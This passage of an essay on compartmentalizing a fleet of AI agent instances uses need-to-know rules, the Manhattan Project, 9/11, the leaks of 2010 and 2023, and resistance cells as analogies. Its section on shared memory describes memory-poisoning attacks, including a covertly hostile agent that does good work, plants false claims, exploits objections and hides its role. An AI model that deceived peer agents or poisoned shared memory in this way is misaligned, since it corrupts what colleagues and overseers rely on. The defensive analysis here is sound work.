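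All these methods make the copies differ somewhat in the weights they store or run. If instance 12 has a module on mine warfare and instance 70 does not, the two may interpret the same photograph differently. They keep a common core, which probably preserves many of their shared conventions. Roland et al. and El Feghali et al. tested their models one at a time, so we can't tell from their results how well differently equipped copies work together.

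Most planning habits would also be in the core, since planning draws on nearly everything the model has learned. A captor who took a copy without the mine warfare module would still have a planner much like the one at headquarters. To prevent this, headquarters would have to plan with a separately trained model, and its own instances would then also find that model's choices harder to anticipate.

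### False reports in shared memory

Compartments can keep false information from spreading within the fleet, as well as keeping information from leaking out. A turned instance can lie to the instances it messages. If it also writes to a shared memory, its lies can reach instances it has never contacted, including some that start after headquarters has discovered that it was turned.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the mechanism formally for an agent that works through a series of sessions. After session $t$, the software updates the memory from the session's record $\tau_t$: $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$. Before the next session, it retrieves whatever seems relevant to the new task $x_{t+1}$ and adds it to the context: $c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1})$. If $\tau_t$ contains a false statement, the update can store it and a later retrieval can bring it back. The attacker in *MemoryDojo* only plants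 text in something an honest agent reads, such as a document or a message, and doesn't control the agent or its memory.

Suppose instance 12 of the fleet has been turned and writes to the common log that the enemy has mined the second bridge. Instance 70 reads the entry, takes another road and records "avoided second bridge, mined". Instance 71 now finds two entries. Both come from the same lie, but the second looks like confirmation because an honest instance wrote it.

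An adversary can make the lie more convincing by doing good work. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack in which a hostile member of a team of agents solves a task correctly but copies a false claim into its answer. The team keeps records of its successes in shared memory, so the false claim is stored too. On a later task, the hostile member finds the record, argues that it applies and uses it to push the team towards a wrong answer. It has instructions to turn the others' objections to its advantage and never to reveal its role. Instance 12 could likewise file a week of accurate sightings that include one false remark about how much weight the second bridge can carry.

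Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit in this way. This is a problem for anyone who wants copies to coordinate by sharing everything, because an agent that saves and reads more has more chances to pick up a lie. They also found that existing defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) do not cover attacks on memory. That fits the bridge example, since "the second bridge is mined" contains no instruction for a filter to catch.

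Dividing the memory limits how far a false entry can spread. The entry can reach the other 99 instances if all hundred use one log, but only nine if each group of ten has its own log and nobody copies entries between groups. Once headquarters discovers the compromised instance, it also knows which log to distrust. Jing and colleagues suggest that partitioned memory, separate privileges and monitoring of how messages spread may be more durable than generic prompt filtering. They list recovery from corrupted shared memory as an open problem, along with whether a record of a claim's source survives when an agent summarizes the claim.

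However, the partition also keeps out true reports from other groups, including any that would expose a lie. Headquarters can relay reports between groups, but it has to check each one first, perhaps by sending another drone, and instance 70 has to wait for the answer.

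## Need-to-know rules in government and the military

Governments had to decide how much each member of an organization should know long before AI instances existed. Under published US rules, even a trusted official may read a secret only if their work requires it. In some American cases this rule kept information from people who needed it, while in other cases loose access let one person give away many secrets.

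### Clearance, classification level and need-to-know

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for most classified information in the United States. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, was still issuing notices under the order in September 2025 (ISOO, 2025). Officials classify information at one of three levels, according to how much damage to national security they would expect its disclosure to cause. The levels are Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage").

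A person must meet three conditions to read classified information. An agency must have granted him a clearance, which is a finding that he is eligible for access. He must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. He must also have a need-to-know, which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that he needs that particular information to do his part in a legitimate government task.

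A classification level applies to information and a clearance applies to a person, while need-to-know connects a particular person with a particular piece of information. A colonel with a Top Secret clearance has no right to read a Confidential file about a ship he has nothing to do with. *Access to Classified Information* (1995), an earlier presidential order published in the Federal Register, also separates need-to-know from "need for access", which means only that an employee's job requires classified information at some level.

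Whoever holds the information usually makes the decision. The 1995 order assigns it to "an authorized holder", and the government's briefing for cleared employees makes them responsible for checking a colleague's identity, clearance and need-to-know before showing him anything. This is hard to do well because the holder may know little about the other person's work, and the other person can't ask for information he has never heard of. In the earlier example, instance 12 has no reason to warn instance 70 about the mined crossing unless it knows that instance 70 has to cross there.

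Computer scientists have a related rule, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called least privilege. In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems, they proposed that every program and every user should operate with the fewest privileges needed to complete the job, and gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example. Least privilege is broader because it also covers the power to change a file, send a message or start a program. Saltzer and Schroeder meant it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. A computer can enforce it mechanically once someone has decided what the job requires.

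| Term | What it applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification level | A piece of information | The plan for the river crossing is Secret |
| Clearance | A person | A supply officer may hold information up to Top Secret |
| Need-to-know | A person and a specific piece of information | The supply officer may read the crossing plan, but not the plan for an air raid elsewhere |
| Least privilege | A user or program and everything it can do on a computer | The supply officer's software can read the route but not change it |

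Clearance would do little to distinguish between copies of one model. An army that tested a model and found it trustworthy would in effect have cleared every instance with the same weights and instructions, and if it found a flaw, it would have to withdraw clearance from all of them. What each instance may know could then differ only by its task or by how easily an enemy could reach it. The 2009 order makes some allowance for exposure by requiring agencies to have special contingency plans for classified information they use in or near hostile areas.

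### Compartments and codewords

American intelligence agencies give extra protection to secrets about their sources and methods. They call this material sensitive compartmented information and divide it into control systems, which can have compartments and sub-compartments. Each has a codeword or abbreviation, such as SI for intercepted communications or TK for intelligence from satellites. A page marked TOP SECRET//SI-G/TK//NOFORN contains Top Secret information from SI's Gamma compartment and from TK, and officials may not release it to foreigners. A compartment can contain information at any classification level, although people sometimes describe compartments as levels above Top Secret.

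A Top Secret clearance makes an officer eligible for a compartment but does not give him access to it. He also needs explicit permission, and he must sign another nondisclosure agreement and receive a briefing, which officials call "reading in". The security staff record his access in a register, and he signs again when he leaves the compartment. He may read or discuss the material only in specially secured rooms.

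Compartments can also separate a source from what the source reports. The control system for human informants has one compartment for operations and another for the informants' reports. In principle, an analyst can then read what an informant said without learning who he is or how his handlers meet him, so the informant is safer if someone captures or bribes the analyst. However, an analyst who suspects that the informant is lying has less information to check, just as instance 70 would have trouble checking a report that reached it without instance 12's name.

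Outside the intelligence system, agencies can set up special access programs, with stricter rules than the classification level requires. Under the 2009 order, only a few senior officials may create one, and they normally have to find that the information is exceptionally vulnerable or under exceptional threat. They must keep the number of programs to a minimum and review each one every year. The oversight office may inspect them, but for the most sensitive ones, an agency head can limit the office's access to its director. Very few outsiders could then notice if such a program were badly run.

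Like the fleet's messages, unclassified facts can reveal more together than separately. The 2009 order therefore lets officials classify a collection of them if it shows a connection that no single item shows.

A list of who knows a secret is useful both before and after a capture. In April 1944, German torpedo boats attacked American landing ships that were rehearsing the invasion of Normandy off the south coast of England. Thousands of people were working on the invasion, but only a small number knew the whole plan, and their names were on a special list. Ten officers on the list were missing after the attack, and the planners feared that the Germans had captured some of them until searchers found all ten bodies. If every officer on those ships had known the plan, the planners would have had to account for far more people before they could trust the plan again.

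### The Manhattan Project

From September 1942, General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, directed the American project to build an atomic bomb. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), he wrote that he made certain each member "thoroughly understood his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more". According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between the project's sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* reports that construction workers and low-level engineers generally wore red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required, while leading scientists wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was a bomb.

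Groves also withheld information from his superiors. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, he recalled that the project at one point could not develop the barrier, a porous material for enriching uranium. He saw no reason to report this, and he said he would not have told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, "anything about what really counted". He added that nobody in his superior's position should have let him go "freewheeling" like this. It worked out well, but if the project had failed, few people outside it could have seen the failure coming. Secrecy meant to keep information from an enemy can also hide mistakes from the people responsible for correcting them.

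The scientists objected to the restrictions. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and insisted that its leading scientists needed weekly meetings to solve difficult problems. Groves allowed this openness, but only "inside the fence". In effect, Los Alamos became one large compartment whose senior members shared most of what they knew with one another and little with outsiders.

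In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman describes what scientists could gain by learning about work outside their own group. Before he moved to Los Alamos, his laboratory at Princeton sent him to Chicago to learn about every group's work on the bomb. One group there had spent three months on a problem, and they solved it in half an hour after he suggested another approach. At Los Alamos, he later found technicians working slowly, punching numbers into calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb. By Feynman's account, once he had told them, they began to work at night without supervision and to invent better methods.

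The technicians' case doesn't quite fit team theory, which assumes that members want the same result from the start, because knowing the purpose of their work also made the technicians want to do it. An instance that already tries to do every task as well as it can might gain less motivation from being told the purpose, but it could still use that knowledge to find a better method.

Groves's rule had its most dangerous consequence at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated explosive uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238. The senior people there knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people below them did not know what the work was. Los Alamos had sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 was in a sample, but Oak Ridge kept getting the measurements wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to find out why. The Army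 at first refused, because its policy was to keep all the information from Los Alamos in one place.

At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified, and they saw no reason not to. "Won't it explode?" he asked. The question alarmed the workers, and Feynman recalled that the Army took their alarm as proof that it should not have let any information reach them.

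The Army had considered the risk. It knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and that the plant would never have that much in one place. But it did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. In a solution, less than a tenth of the 20 kilograms, and perhaps as little as a hundredth, could start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill people nearby, though the reaction would not explode like a bomb.

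Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much uranium could safely accumulate, one for solutions and one for dry powder in boxes. Feynman went to Oak Ridge with the results and found the situation was even worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room, but not the boxes in the room on the other side of the wall. The plant could fix the problems fairly simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing the boxes further apart.

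A lieutenant then told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that nobody could obey such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless he could explain. The colonel asked for five minutes to think. Feynman then "told them all about neutrons", according to his memoir, excerpted in Bayou Renaissance Man's *Saturday Snippet* (2020).

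The boxes on either side of the wall illustrate Feynman's point. Workers could follow a limit on the number of boxes in each room and still build up a dangerous amount, because neutrons can pass through a wall. The people writing the rules have to foresee every way of storing the material, but a worker who knows the physics can recognize a danger they missed.

Feynman told the story decades later and enjoyed telling stories, so his dialogue is probably not exact. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. Even if the details are off, the case shows how hard it is to decide from outside what someone needs to know. The Army withheld the physics because it thought the workers could be safe without it, and compartmentalization separated the workers from the people who could have corrected this mistake. Segrè discovered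 the danger only because a different problem had brought him to Oak Ridge.

Copies of a capable model would not make quite the same mistake, since they would have learned in training that water slows neutrons. But an instance told to store "green liquid" but not told that it contained uranium would not know that the physics mattered.

People also find ways around rules that slow them down. After the war, Frederic de Hoffmann had to decide which Los Alamos documents the government could release. The library kept them in a vault behind armed guards, and he got tired of going back and forth, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman, who picked locks as a hobby, guessed that de Hoffmann would use a mathematical constant as a combination. He opened one cabinet with the digits of *e*, 27-18-28, and all nine had the same combination.

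Openness inside Los Alamos also created a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come with the British, worked in the laboratory's theoretical division and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist there who also spied for the Soviets, could supply only rough sketches. Their training explains part of the difference, but Fuchs also had far wider access. A strict need-to-know rule might have kept some subjects from him, but not the bomb's design, because he needed to know it for his work.

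We can't tell how much the compartments elsewhere protected. The news from Hiroshima astonished the world, so the project had kept its purpose well hidden from the public. But Groves also used guards, mail censorship, travel restrictions and counterintelligence officers, and we have no comparable project that used these measures without compartments. A spy whom compartments kept from learning anything useful at Oak Ridge would have left little trace in the archives.

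### From need to know to need to share

On 11 September 2001 members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission, which the US government set up to investigate, reported in 2004 that different agencies had not combined what they knew about two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected al-Qaeda members in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa. By March it had a report that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not add the two men to its watchlist until late August 2001.

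In June 2001, FBI agents investigating al-Qaeda's attack on an American warship, the USS *Cole*, met CIA and FBI analysts in New York. The agents saw photographs from the Malaysian meeting and wanted to know more. A CIA analyst in the room knew about the visa and the flight but did not mention them. He later told the Commission's investigators that he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. An FBI analyst at the meeting had assumed he would speak up if he knew anything. The agents left without information that might have led them to look for Mihdhar.

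The Commission thought that detaining the two men could have derailed the plot, but it could not say that it would have. Need-to-know rules were only part of the problem. Some officials misunderstood the legal rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations, and others failed to pass on reports they were free to share.

Still, the Commission faulted the need-to-know system in general for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also found that the system creates poor incentives, because officials risk punishment for sharing too much but usually lose nothing by sharing too little. It recommended replacing "need to know" with "need to share". A fleet of AI instances that all want the same result should not have the incentive problem, but it would still have to predict who needs what. If headquarters makes that prediction for the whole fleet,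 it has to know a great deal about every instance's work.

The Obama administration moved the rules somewhat towards sharing without abolishing need-to-know. Its 2009 order lets an agency pass on secrets it received from another agency without asking first, provided the recipient meets the usual conditions and the originator has not marked the document as requiring consent. Documents that predate the order still can't be passed on without the originator's consent. Agencies must make classified information available "to the maximum extent possible" to people who qualify for it. In an emergency that threatens lives, an agency head may authorize disclosure to people who don't qualify. The agency head must then disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and tell the originator promptly.

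People had written down the underlying facts, and the attack gave investigators a reason to look, so the Commission could trace the warnings that never arrived. When an informant survives because an FBI agent never learned his name, no one investigates why he survived. Comparing known failures to share information with known leaks therefore leaves out most of the benefit compartments are supposed to provide.

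### The leaks of 2010 and 2023

About five weeks after Obama signed the order, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst stationed near Baghdad, began sending documents to the website WikiLeaks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents, including military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and about 250,000 messages between the State Department and its embassies. Manning could read the embassy messages because the State Department had put them in a database on a network it shared with the military.

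One of the first documents WikiLeaks published was a message from the US embassy in Iceland. An analyst studying threats around Baghdad probably had no need for it. Need-to-know still applied on paper, but the network mostly checked whether users were allowed on it, not whether they needed a particular file. The government had made sharing easier without finding an automated check to replace the colleague who might once have asked why an analyst wanted to know.

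After the leak, the State Department disconnected its database from the military network, so analysts who had a use for its messages lost access to them. infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012) describes a government-wide review of how agencies protected secrets, and a new executive order on "responsible sharing and safeguarding". The damage from the leak is harder to measure than the number of documents, partly because an informant who stopped talking to American diplomats over it would not necessarily have explained why. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, expected the consequences for foreign policy to be "fairly modest".

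In 2023 the US government found that Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had been posting secret documents, many about the war in Ukraine, on the chat service Discord. He maintained computers for an intelligence unit and had a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information. He needed access to the systems for his job, but he did not need to read the intelligence on them. Supervisors had noticed him looking at it and told him to stop, but they did not fully report this to security officials.

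The Air Force's inspector general also criticized the unit's practice of inviting its computer staff to intelligence briefings. The unit's leaders wanted the staff to understand why their work mattered, much as Feynman had wanted for the technicians at Los Alamos. The inspector general concluded that the briefings gave the staff more classified information than they needed and made it harder for colleagues to question whether someone like Teixeira should be reading it.

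## Covert cells and what they cost their members

Officials who keep secrets from one another under a need-to-know rule usually know each other's names and jobs. An underground movement can't allow this, because police who arrest one member will ask him to name others. It therefore has to hide members' identities from one another as well as other facts, usually by dividing them into cells.

### How a cell hides its members

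A cell is a small group whose members know each other and almost nothing about the rest of the organization. Molnar, Lybrand and colleagues (1963), in *Undergrounds in Insurgent, Revolutionary, and Resistance Warfare*, a study for the US Army, report that a cell usually has three to seven members, including a leader who assigns work and checks that it gets done. As the movement recruits more people, it creates new cells instead of enlarging the old ones. Members often don't know one another's real names or addresses, and they meet only at times arranged in advance. Members of intelligence cells may never meet at all, because each reports to the leader through a go-between. The study often phrases such practices as rules, but according to its preface they should be treated as hypotheses based on limited evidence.

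An infantry squad is about as small as a cell, but its soldiers know who commands their company and can recognize the men in the next squad. A need-to-know list, such as the one for the invasion of Normandy, restricts a fact to certain people without stopping those people from knowing one another. The members of a cell may know everything about the railway line they are going to blow up, but they can't tell the police who chose the target, where the explosives came from or who else is working nearby.

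Cells still need orders, money and supplies, so something has to connect them. A cut-out is a go-between who lets two parties communicate without knowing each other. If police capture one party, he can describe the cut-out but not the person on the other side. The cut-out is the weak point, since he may have met both. A dead drop (or "maildrop") replaces him with an agreed place where one person leaves a message and another collects it later. Police then have no go-between to interrogate, but if they discover the place they can watch who visits. Molnar and colleagues mention an underground that used the lavatory in a dentist's office, where a courier put papers under the lid of the tank and another courier came for them an hour later.

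Much of the danger falls on couriers. In occupied Poland, women did this work for the leaders of the Home Army, the main resistance organization. When a leader had to travel, a woman went ahead of him with the incriminating papers so that she would face the risk at police checks. The police usually uncovered these couriers within a few months. The Home Army gave them no other duties, which limited what they could reveal, and a special department watched their flats to warn their contacts if the police came.

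Some groups also reportedly train members to hold back information for a set period after capture, so that their contacts have time to hide (Gutfraind, 2014, *Constructing Networks for Cascade Resilience*). A prisoner then has to resist only until his information is out of date, but the others have to use that time. Molnar and colleagues write that when a member misses an appointment, an underground generally assumes that the police have him. His colleagues get new identity papers and move, and the underground may hide his family so that the police can't threaten them.

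This only works if the others notice the arrest in time, and keeping members apart makes that harder. Suppose a prisoner stays silent for 48 hours. If he meets his contact every day, the contact will notice his absence within a day. If they meet once a week, the chance that the next meeting falls within 48 hours of the arrest is 2/7, or about 29%. Rare meetings give the police fewer chances to find the link, but they also delay the discovery of an arrest.

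Since a captured AI instance can't keep silent, the rest of its fleet would have to notice the capture and change its plans before the captors got into the machine.

Separation also reduces the leaders' control. They can't direct every cell, so they set an objective and let each cell plan how to reach it. Two cells may then attack the same target and draw police attention to each other. The leaders may not know how many members they have. Molnar and colleagues describe undergrounds that find out by calling a strike or a demonstration and seeing how quickly the call spreads and how many people respond.

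An underground also has trouble with messages because, like the two generals in the earlier puzzle, it can never be certain that one has got through. It sends an urgent warning by two routes and waits for an acknowledgement. If none arrives, it has to assume that the police have intercepted the message. Presumably it sometimes abandons a good hiding place only because a courier was delayed.

If police arrest a cell's leader, the other members may lose their only link to the movement. Some undergrounds prepare for this by telling each member about a "place of conspiracy", where he can go at a certain hour wearing agreed identifying marks. A representative he can't recognize approaches him and reports his situation to the organization, which checks him before giving him new work. Until then, the movement can't use him, even though the police never caught him.

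### The Francs-tireurs et Partisans

The Francs-tireurs et Partisans (FTP) were a mainly communist resistance movement in France during the Second World War. Spartacus Educational's *Francs-Tireurs Partisans* describes the organization as a pyramid based on triangles of three members, and Gutfraind describes its levels. Two teams of three fighters made a combat group. The group's leader commanded the first team. His lieutenant commanded the second and took over the group if the enemy captured the leader. Three groups made a section, three sections a company and three companies a battalion. If each team's three fighters included its leader, a battalion had 27 groups and 162 fighters, and 13 commanders above them.

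Suppose everybody followed this plan exactly and knew only his own team and the people directly above and below him. The table shows what the police could learn from one arrest and how many fighters would lose their connection to the levels above.

| Person arrested | People he can name | Fighters cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter in the leader's team | 2: his leader and the other fighter | 0 |
| Lieutenant | 3: his two fighters and the group leader | 2 |
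| Group leader | 4: his two fighters, the lieutenant and the section commander | 5 |
| Section commander | 4: three group leaders and the company commander | 18 |
| Company commander | 4: three section commanders and the battalion commander | 54 |
| Battalion commander | 4: three company commanders and his own superior | 162 |

If all 175 people in the battalion knew one another, any prisoner could name 174. Under the plan, nobody can name more than four. However, arrests near the top cut off far more fighters. Gutfraind says that cellular trees in general are very secure but easily break into disconnected pieces.

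The lieutenant needs some way to reach the section commander if he is to replace a captured group leader. If he learns the commander's identity in advance, one more person can betray it. Otherwise he has to rely on something like a place of conspiracy, and the group waits for orders until someone has checked him.

One arrest can also lead to another. A fighter names his group leader, who names the section commander, and so on up to the battalion commander, who is four steps from the fighter. If the police have a one-in-two chance of catching each person before he flees, they reach the battalion commander with probability $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%. If they catch everyone in time, the pyramid only slows them down. Much of the protection that people tend to credit to the cells therefore comes from prisoners staying silent long enough for others to flee.

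The same links that slow the police also slow the movement's own messages. If a fighter in one company wants to warn a fighter in another, the message goes up through his group leader, section commander and company commander to the battalion commander, then down the other side, for a total of eight handovers. If each goes through a dead drop that somebody empties once a day, the warning may take eight days. If each handover succeeds 95% of the time, about a third of such messages never arrive.

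A chain of AI instances could pass a message along in seconds, but any broken link would still stop the message, and any compromised instance in the chain could change it.

Spartacus Educational calls the FTP's organization "a flexible and relatively secure structure", but the police did not always need a prisoner to talk. In 1943 a special police unit in Paris spent months following members of an immigrant branch of the FTP from one meeting to the next. In November it arrested the branch's military leader, Missak Manouchian, when he went to meet Joseph Epstein, who commanded the FTP in the Paris region and was also caught. The cells limited what each member could reveal, but members still had to meet, and anyone who watched the meetings could reconstruct the network.

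### Prosper: a network with weak separation

The Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British organization that supported resistance in occupied countries, ran networks in France that it called circuits. Prosper, one of the largest, worked around Paris until the summer of 1943. Francis Suttill led it under the code name Prosper, with Andrée Borrel as his courier and Gilbert Norman and Jack Agazarian as radio operators. *SOE in France*, the official history, also includes France Antelme and Noor Inayat Khan in the Prosper circle.

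Suttill, Borrel and the two radio operators knew one another well and met often. Trained operators were scarce, so Agazarian sent messages for about two dozen agents, including some from other circuits. Several agents also used the flat of two sisters, Germaine and Madeleine Tambour, as a maildrop and meeting place. The Germans arrested the sisters in April 1943.

On 21 June, German police stopped a car at Dhuizon, a village south of Orléans. Pierre Culioli and Yvonne Rudellat, who ran one of Prosper's local groups, were taking two newly arrived Canadian agents to catch a train to Paris. The car also contained radio parts and uncoded messages for agents in the city. Within three days the Germans had arrested Norman, Borrel and Suttill. Over the following weeks they seized the circuit's stores of weapons and arrested many of the French men and women who had worked with it, probably hundreds.

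Historians disagree about how the Germans found the leaders. The messages in the car, the April arrests or a traitor may have led to them. Henri Déricourt, who organized secret flights for SOE, was in contact with the German security service. If he was the main source, stricter cells would have helped only by also separating him from the agents he moved, which would have been difficult because they all needed his planes.

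The damage continued because the Germans used Norman's radio to send London messages in his name, as an adversary would with an AI instance it had turned. SOE had given its operators two security checks, small signals in the text that showed they were free. One of the false messages lacked the second check, and London replied by scolding Norman for forgetting it. In July another message gave a Paris address where Norman could supposedly be found. Agazarian, who had gone home to England in June, came back and went there to look for him, and the Germans arrested him. They caught Inayat Khan in October and used her radio as well. The following February, Antelme parachuted into France and was met by Germans who had arranged his reception over her radio. All five people whom *SOE in France* lists in the circle died in German captivity.

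SOE asked its agents to hold out for 48 hours after capture if they could. Doing so might have protected a contact whose only connection to the prisoner was a meeting place. It could do little to protect agents whose names or addresses were already written down, or to help people in London who trusted the radio messages they received.

Suttill would have had difficulty keeping his people apart. A separate operator for every group would have required radios and trained people that SOE didn't have, and groups without an operator would have had to send couriers to someone who did. Weapons came by parachute on moonlit nights, so a local group had to know in time which field to wait in. Sharing an operator gave many agents a fast connection to London, but the capture of that operator could endanger all of them.

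### The FLN in Algiers: a network of strict cells

The National Liberation Front (FLN) fought for Algeria's independence from France between 1954 and 1962. In 1956 and 1957 its Algiers network, which Saadi Yacef directed from the Casbah, the old Muslim quarter, carried out bombings and shootings across the city. French officers who fought it later described a pyramid of small cells, in which a member typically knew the person who had recruited him and the two people he had recruited. The people who made, stored and planted bombs formed a separate network, whose branches communicated with their chief through maildrops.

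In January 1957 the French government gave police powers in Algiers to General Jacques Massu's paratroopers. They sealed off the Casbah, arrested thousands of people without trial and tortured many of them. A prisoner in a cell could usually name only one superior, so the paratroopers tried to get that name quickly and seize the next man before he heard of the arrest. They often worked at night, when a curfew kept people from moving around the city. Officers gradually filled in a chart of the organization's pyramid with the names they obtained. The organization had relied on separating its members to slow the police, but mass arrests and torture let the army trace them from many points at once.

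The FLN's tactics helped the French too. At the end of January it called an eight-day general strike to show the United Nations that it had popular support. Molnar and colleagues describe strikes as a way for leaders to measure a movement without revealing its members. In Algiers, however, soldiers forced open the shops, rounded up the strikers, and broke the strike within days. An action that needs everybody to take part exposes the people whom the cells are meant to hide.

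In February the paratroopers seized much of the network's stock of bombs and captured Larbi Ben M'hidi, one of the FLN's most senior leaders, whom they killed in custody. The rest of the FLN's leadership committee left the city, and the FLN then had a command abroad, usually in Tunisia. Yacef had to rebuild the network with little direction from his superiors. The bombings largely stopped for some months, then resumed in June.

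That summer the French turned Hacène Guendriche, one of Yacef's senior men, who continued to exchange letters with Yacef through maildrops. Because they communicated this way, Guendriche did not know Yacef's address, and Yacef could not see that Guendriche was now working with French officers. By following the couriers, the French found Yacef's hiding place and arrested him in September. His deputy, Ali Ammar, known as Ali la Pointe, died in October when paratroopers blew up the house where he was hiding.

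The paratroopers took about nine months to destroy Yacef's network, while the Germans had captured Prosper's leaders three days after Dhuizon. This is partly because the cell structure meant the French had to keep finding the next link. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cells, because the Germans had been collecting leads on Prosper for months before the arrests, and Yacef could hide among people who largely supported him.

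Separation hurt the FLN, as we can see from Guendriche's letters, the months without bombings and a later purge. In 1958 Captain Paul-Alain Léger, who had run the turned agents in Algiers, planted false evidence that other FLN units contained French spies. Colonel Amirouche, the FLN's commander in the mountains of Kabylia, believed it and had hundreds, possibly thousands, of his own people tortured and killed. Members who know little about one another's contacts and work have trouble proving that an accused colleague is innocent.

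An underground can also withhold information to catch a real informer. Molnar and colleagues describe a test in which the leaders move a meeting without telling the person they suspect, then watch the original place. If the police turn up there, only the suspect can have sent them. The test works on one suspect at a time, but Amirouche suspected whole units, and the false confessions he got through torture seemed to confirm the plot.

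### Do real covert networks fit the pattern?

These cases suggest that a network gives up efficiency to gain secrecy. Sociologists call this the secrecy-efficiency trade-off, and predict that covert networks will be sparse, with few of the possible connections between members, and decentralized, with no members who have far more connections than the rest. In *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off*, Crossley, Edwards and colleagues (2012) object that much of the earlier work is theoretical, and that almost everyone who claims empirical support relies on one study of the people behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. They add that those people were only a small, expendable part of al-Qaeda, so the rest of the organization may have had a different shape.

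Criminal networks often don't fit the cell model. In a study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment, the conspirators' top executives had to meet in person because their decisions were too complicated to make through scattered intermediaries. Some theorists expect secrecy to favour a central hub, because a hub keeps chains short and so gives the police fewer handovers to intercept. Others expect dense connections, which help members trust one another and enforce security rules. Theorists disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Sparse networks limit the damage after someone is caught, while dense or centralized ones may make it less likely that anyone is caught.

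Crossley and colleagues also doubt that members can design their networks. The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, adopted cells in the 1970s to improve its security. Its South Armagh Brigade, one of the most effective, refused to change. Elsewhere, members of different cells already knew each other as relatives and neighbours, which reorganising couldn't undo, and their communities often knew who belonged to the IRA. The cells that worked best were in Britain, where distance separated them from the others.

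In *Covert networks*, Oliver (2014) reviewed the wider literature and found no agreement on what covert networks look like, and no evidence that members can plan their network's structure or even see all of it. The field also groups together very different kinds of secrecy. Hiding an affair carries different dangers from hiding a bomb, and a network may hide its plans while publicizing its leader's name. One study found that covert participants in an online game had fewer connections than other players, while a study of child exploitation websites found the opposite.

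Crossley and colleagues tested the trade-off on a new case, the British suffragettes, who broke the law to win votes for women. Until 1912 most suffragettes wanted to be arrested, because trials and imprisonment brought publicity and donations. In 1913 and 1914 they turned to arson and bombing, which carried longer sentences, and many tried to avoid arrest. The government's record of suffragette trials lists 1,992 court appearances by 1,214 people from 1906 to 1914. Crossley and colleagues counted two suffragettes as connected if they had appeared in court together.

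They divided the campaign into five phases. The average suffragette had between 40 and 92 connections in the first four phases and nine in the last. The largest connected group contained over 90% of the people in each earlier phase but 52% in the last. A standard measure of how much a network centres on a few well-connected people was between 23% and 48% in the earlier phases and 14% in the last. The remaining connections formed small, dense clusters that resembled cells, although nobody seems to have planned them. These results support the trade-off that Crossley and colleagues had criticized.

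In the final phase, 77% of defendants were in court for the first time, slightly more than in the two phases before. This contradicts another prediction, that secrecy would make people rely on those they already trusted and so bring in fewer newcomers. Experienced activists were more likely than newcomers to appear in court alone.

The drop from 40 or more connections to nine probably overstates the effect of secrecy. A deputation to Parliament took a crowd, so a single trial could connect dozens of women, while one or two people could set fire to an empty house. The change in tactics would have reduced the number of shared trials even if the women had kept meeting as often as before. The records also omit people who planned attacks or hid fugitives, and anyone the police never caught. Crossley and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and add that a leadership crisis may also have broken the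 movement into smaller groups.

The variety of real networks counts against the idea that secrecy produces one typical shape, but separating members still has drawbacks. Crossley, in a later article on terrorist and criminal groups, writes that resources tend to move more slowly in decentralized networks, that information gets distorted as it passes through many hands, and that coordination is harder. The price-fixers who kept meeting in person avoided these problems but accepted a greater risk of exposure. How much a network gives up for secrecy depends on its tasks and its enemies, so mathematical models of the problem don't yield a single best shape.

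The operator of an AI fleet can separate its members more freely than the IRA could, because instances have no relatives in other cells and headquarters can decide from the start which of them may exchange messages. But separating them only helps if the work allows it. The suffragettes' trials became more numerous as their connections thinned out, because one fire didn't depend on another. Instance 70, by contrast, can't cross the river safely without knowing what instance 12 has seen, so it is more like an agent waiting in a field for Suttill's radio operator to say when the plane will come.

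## Models of secrecy against coordination

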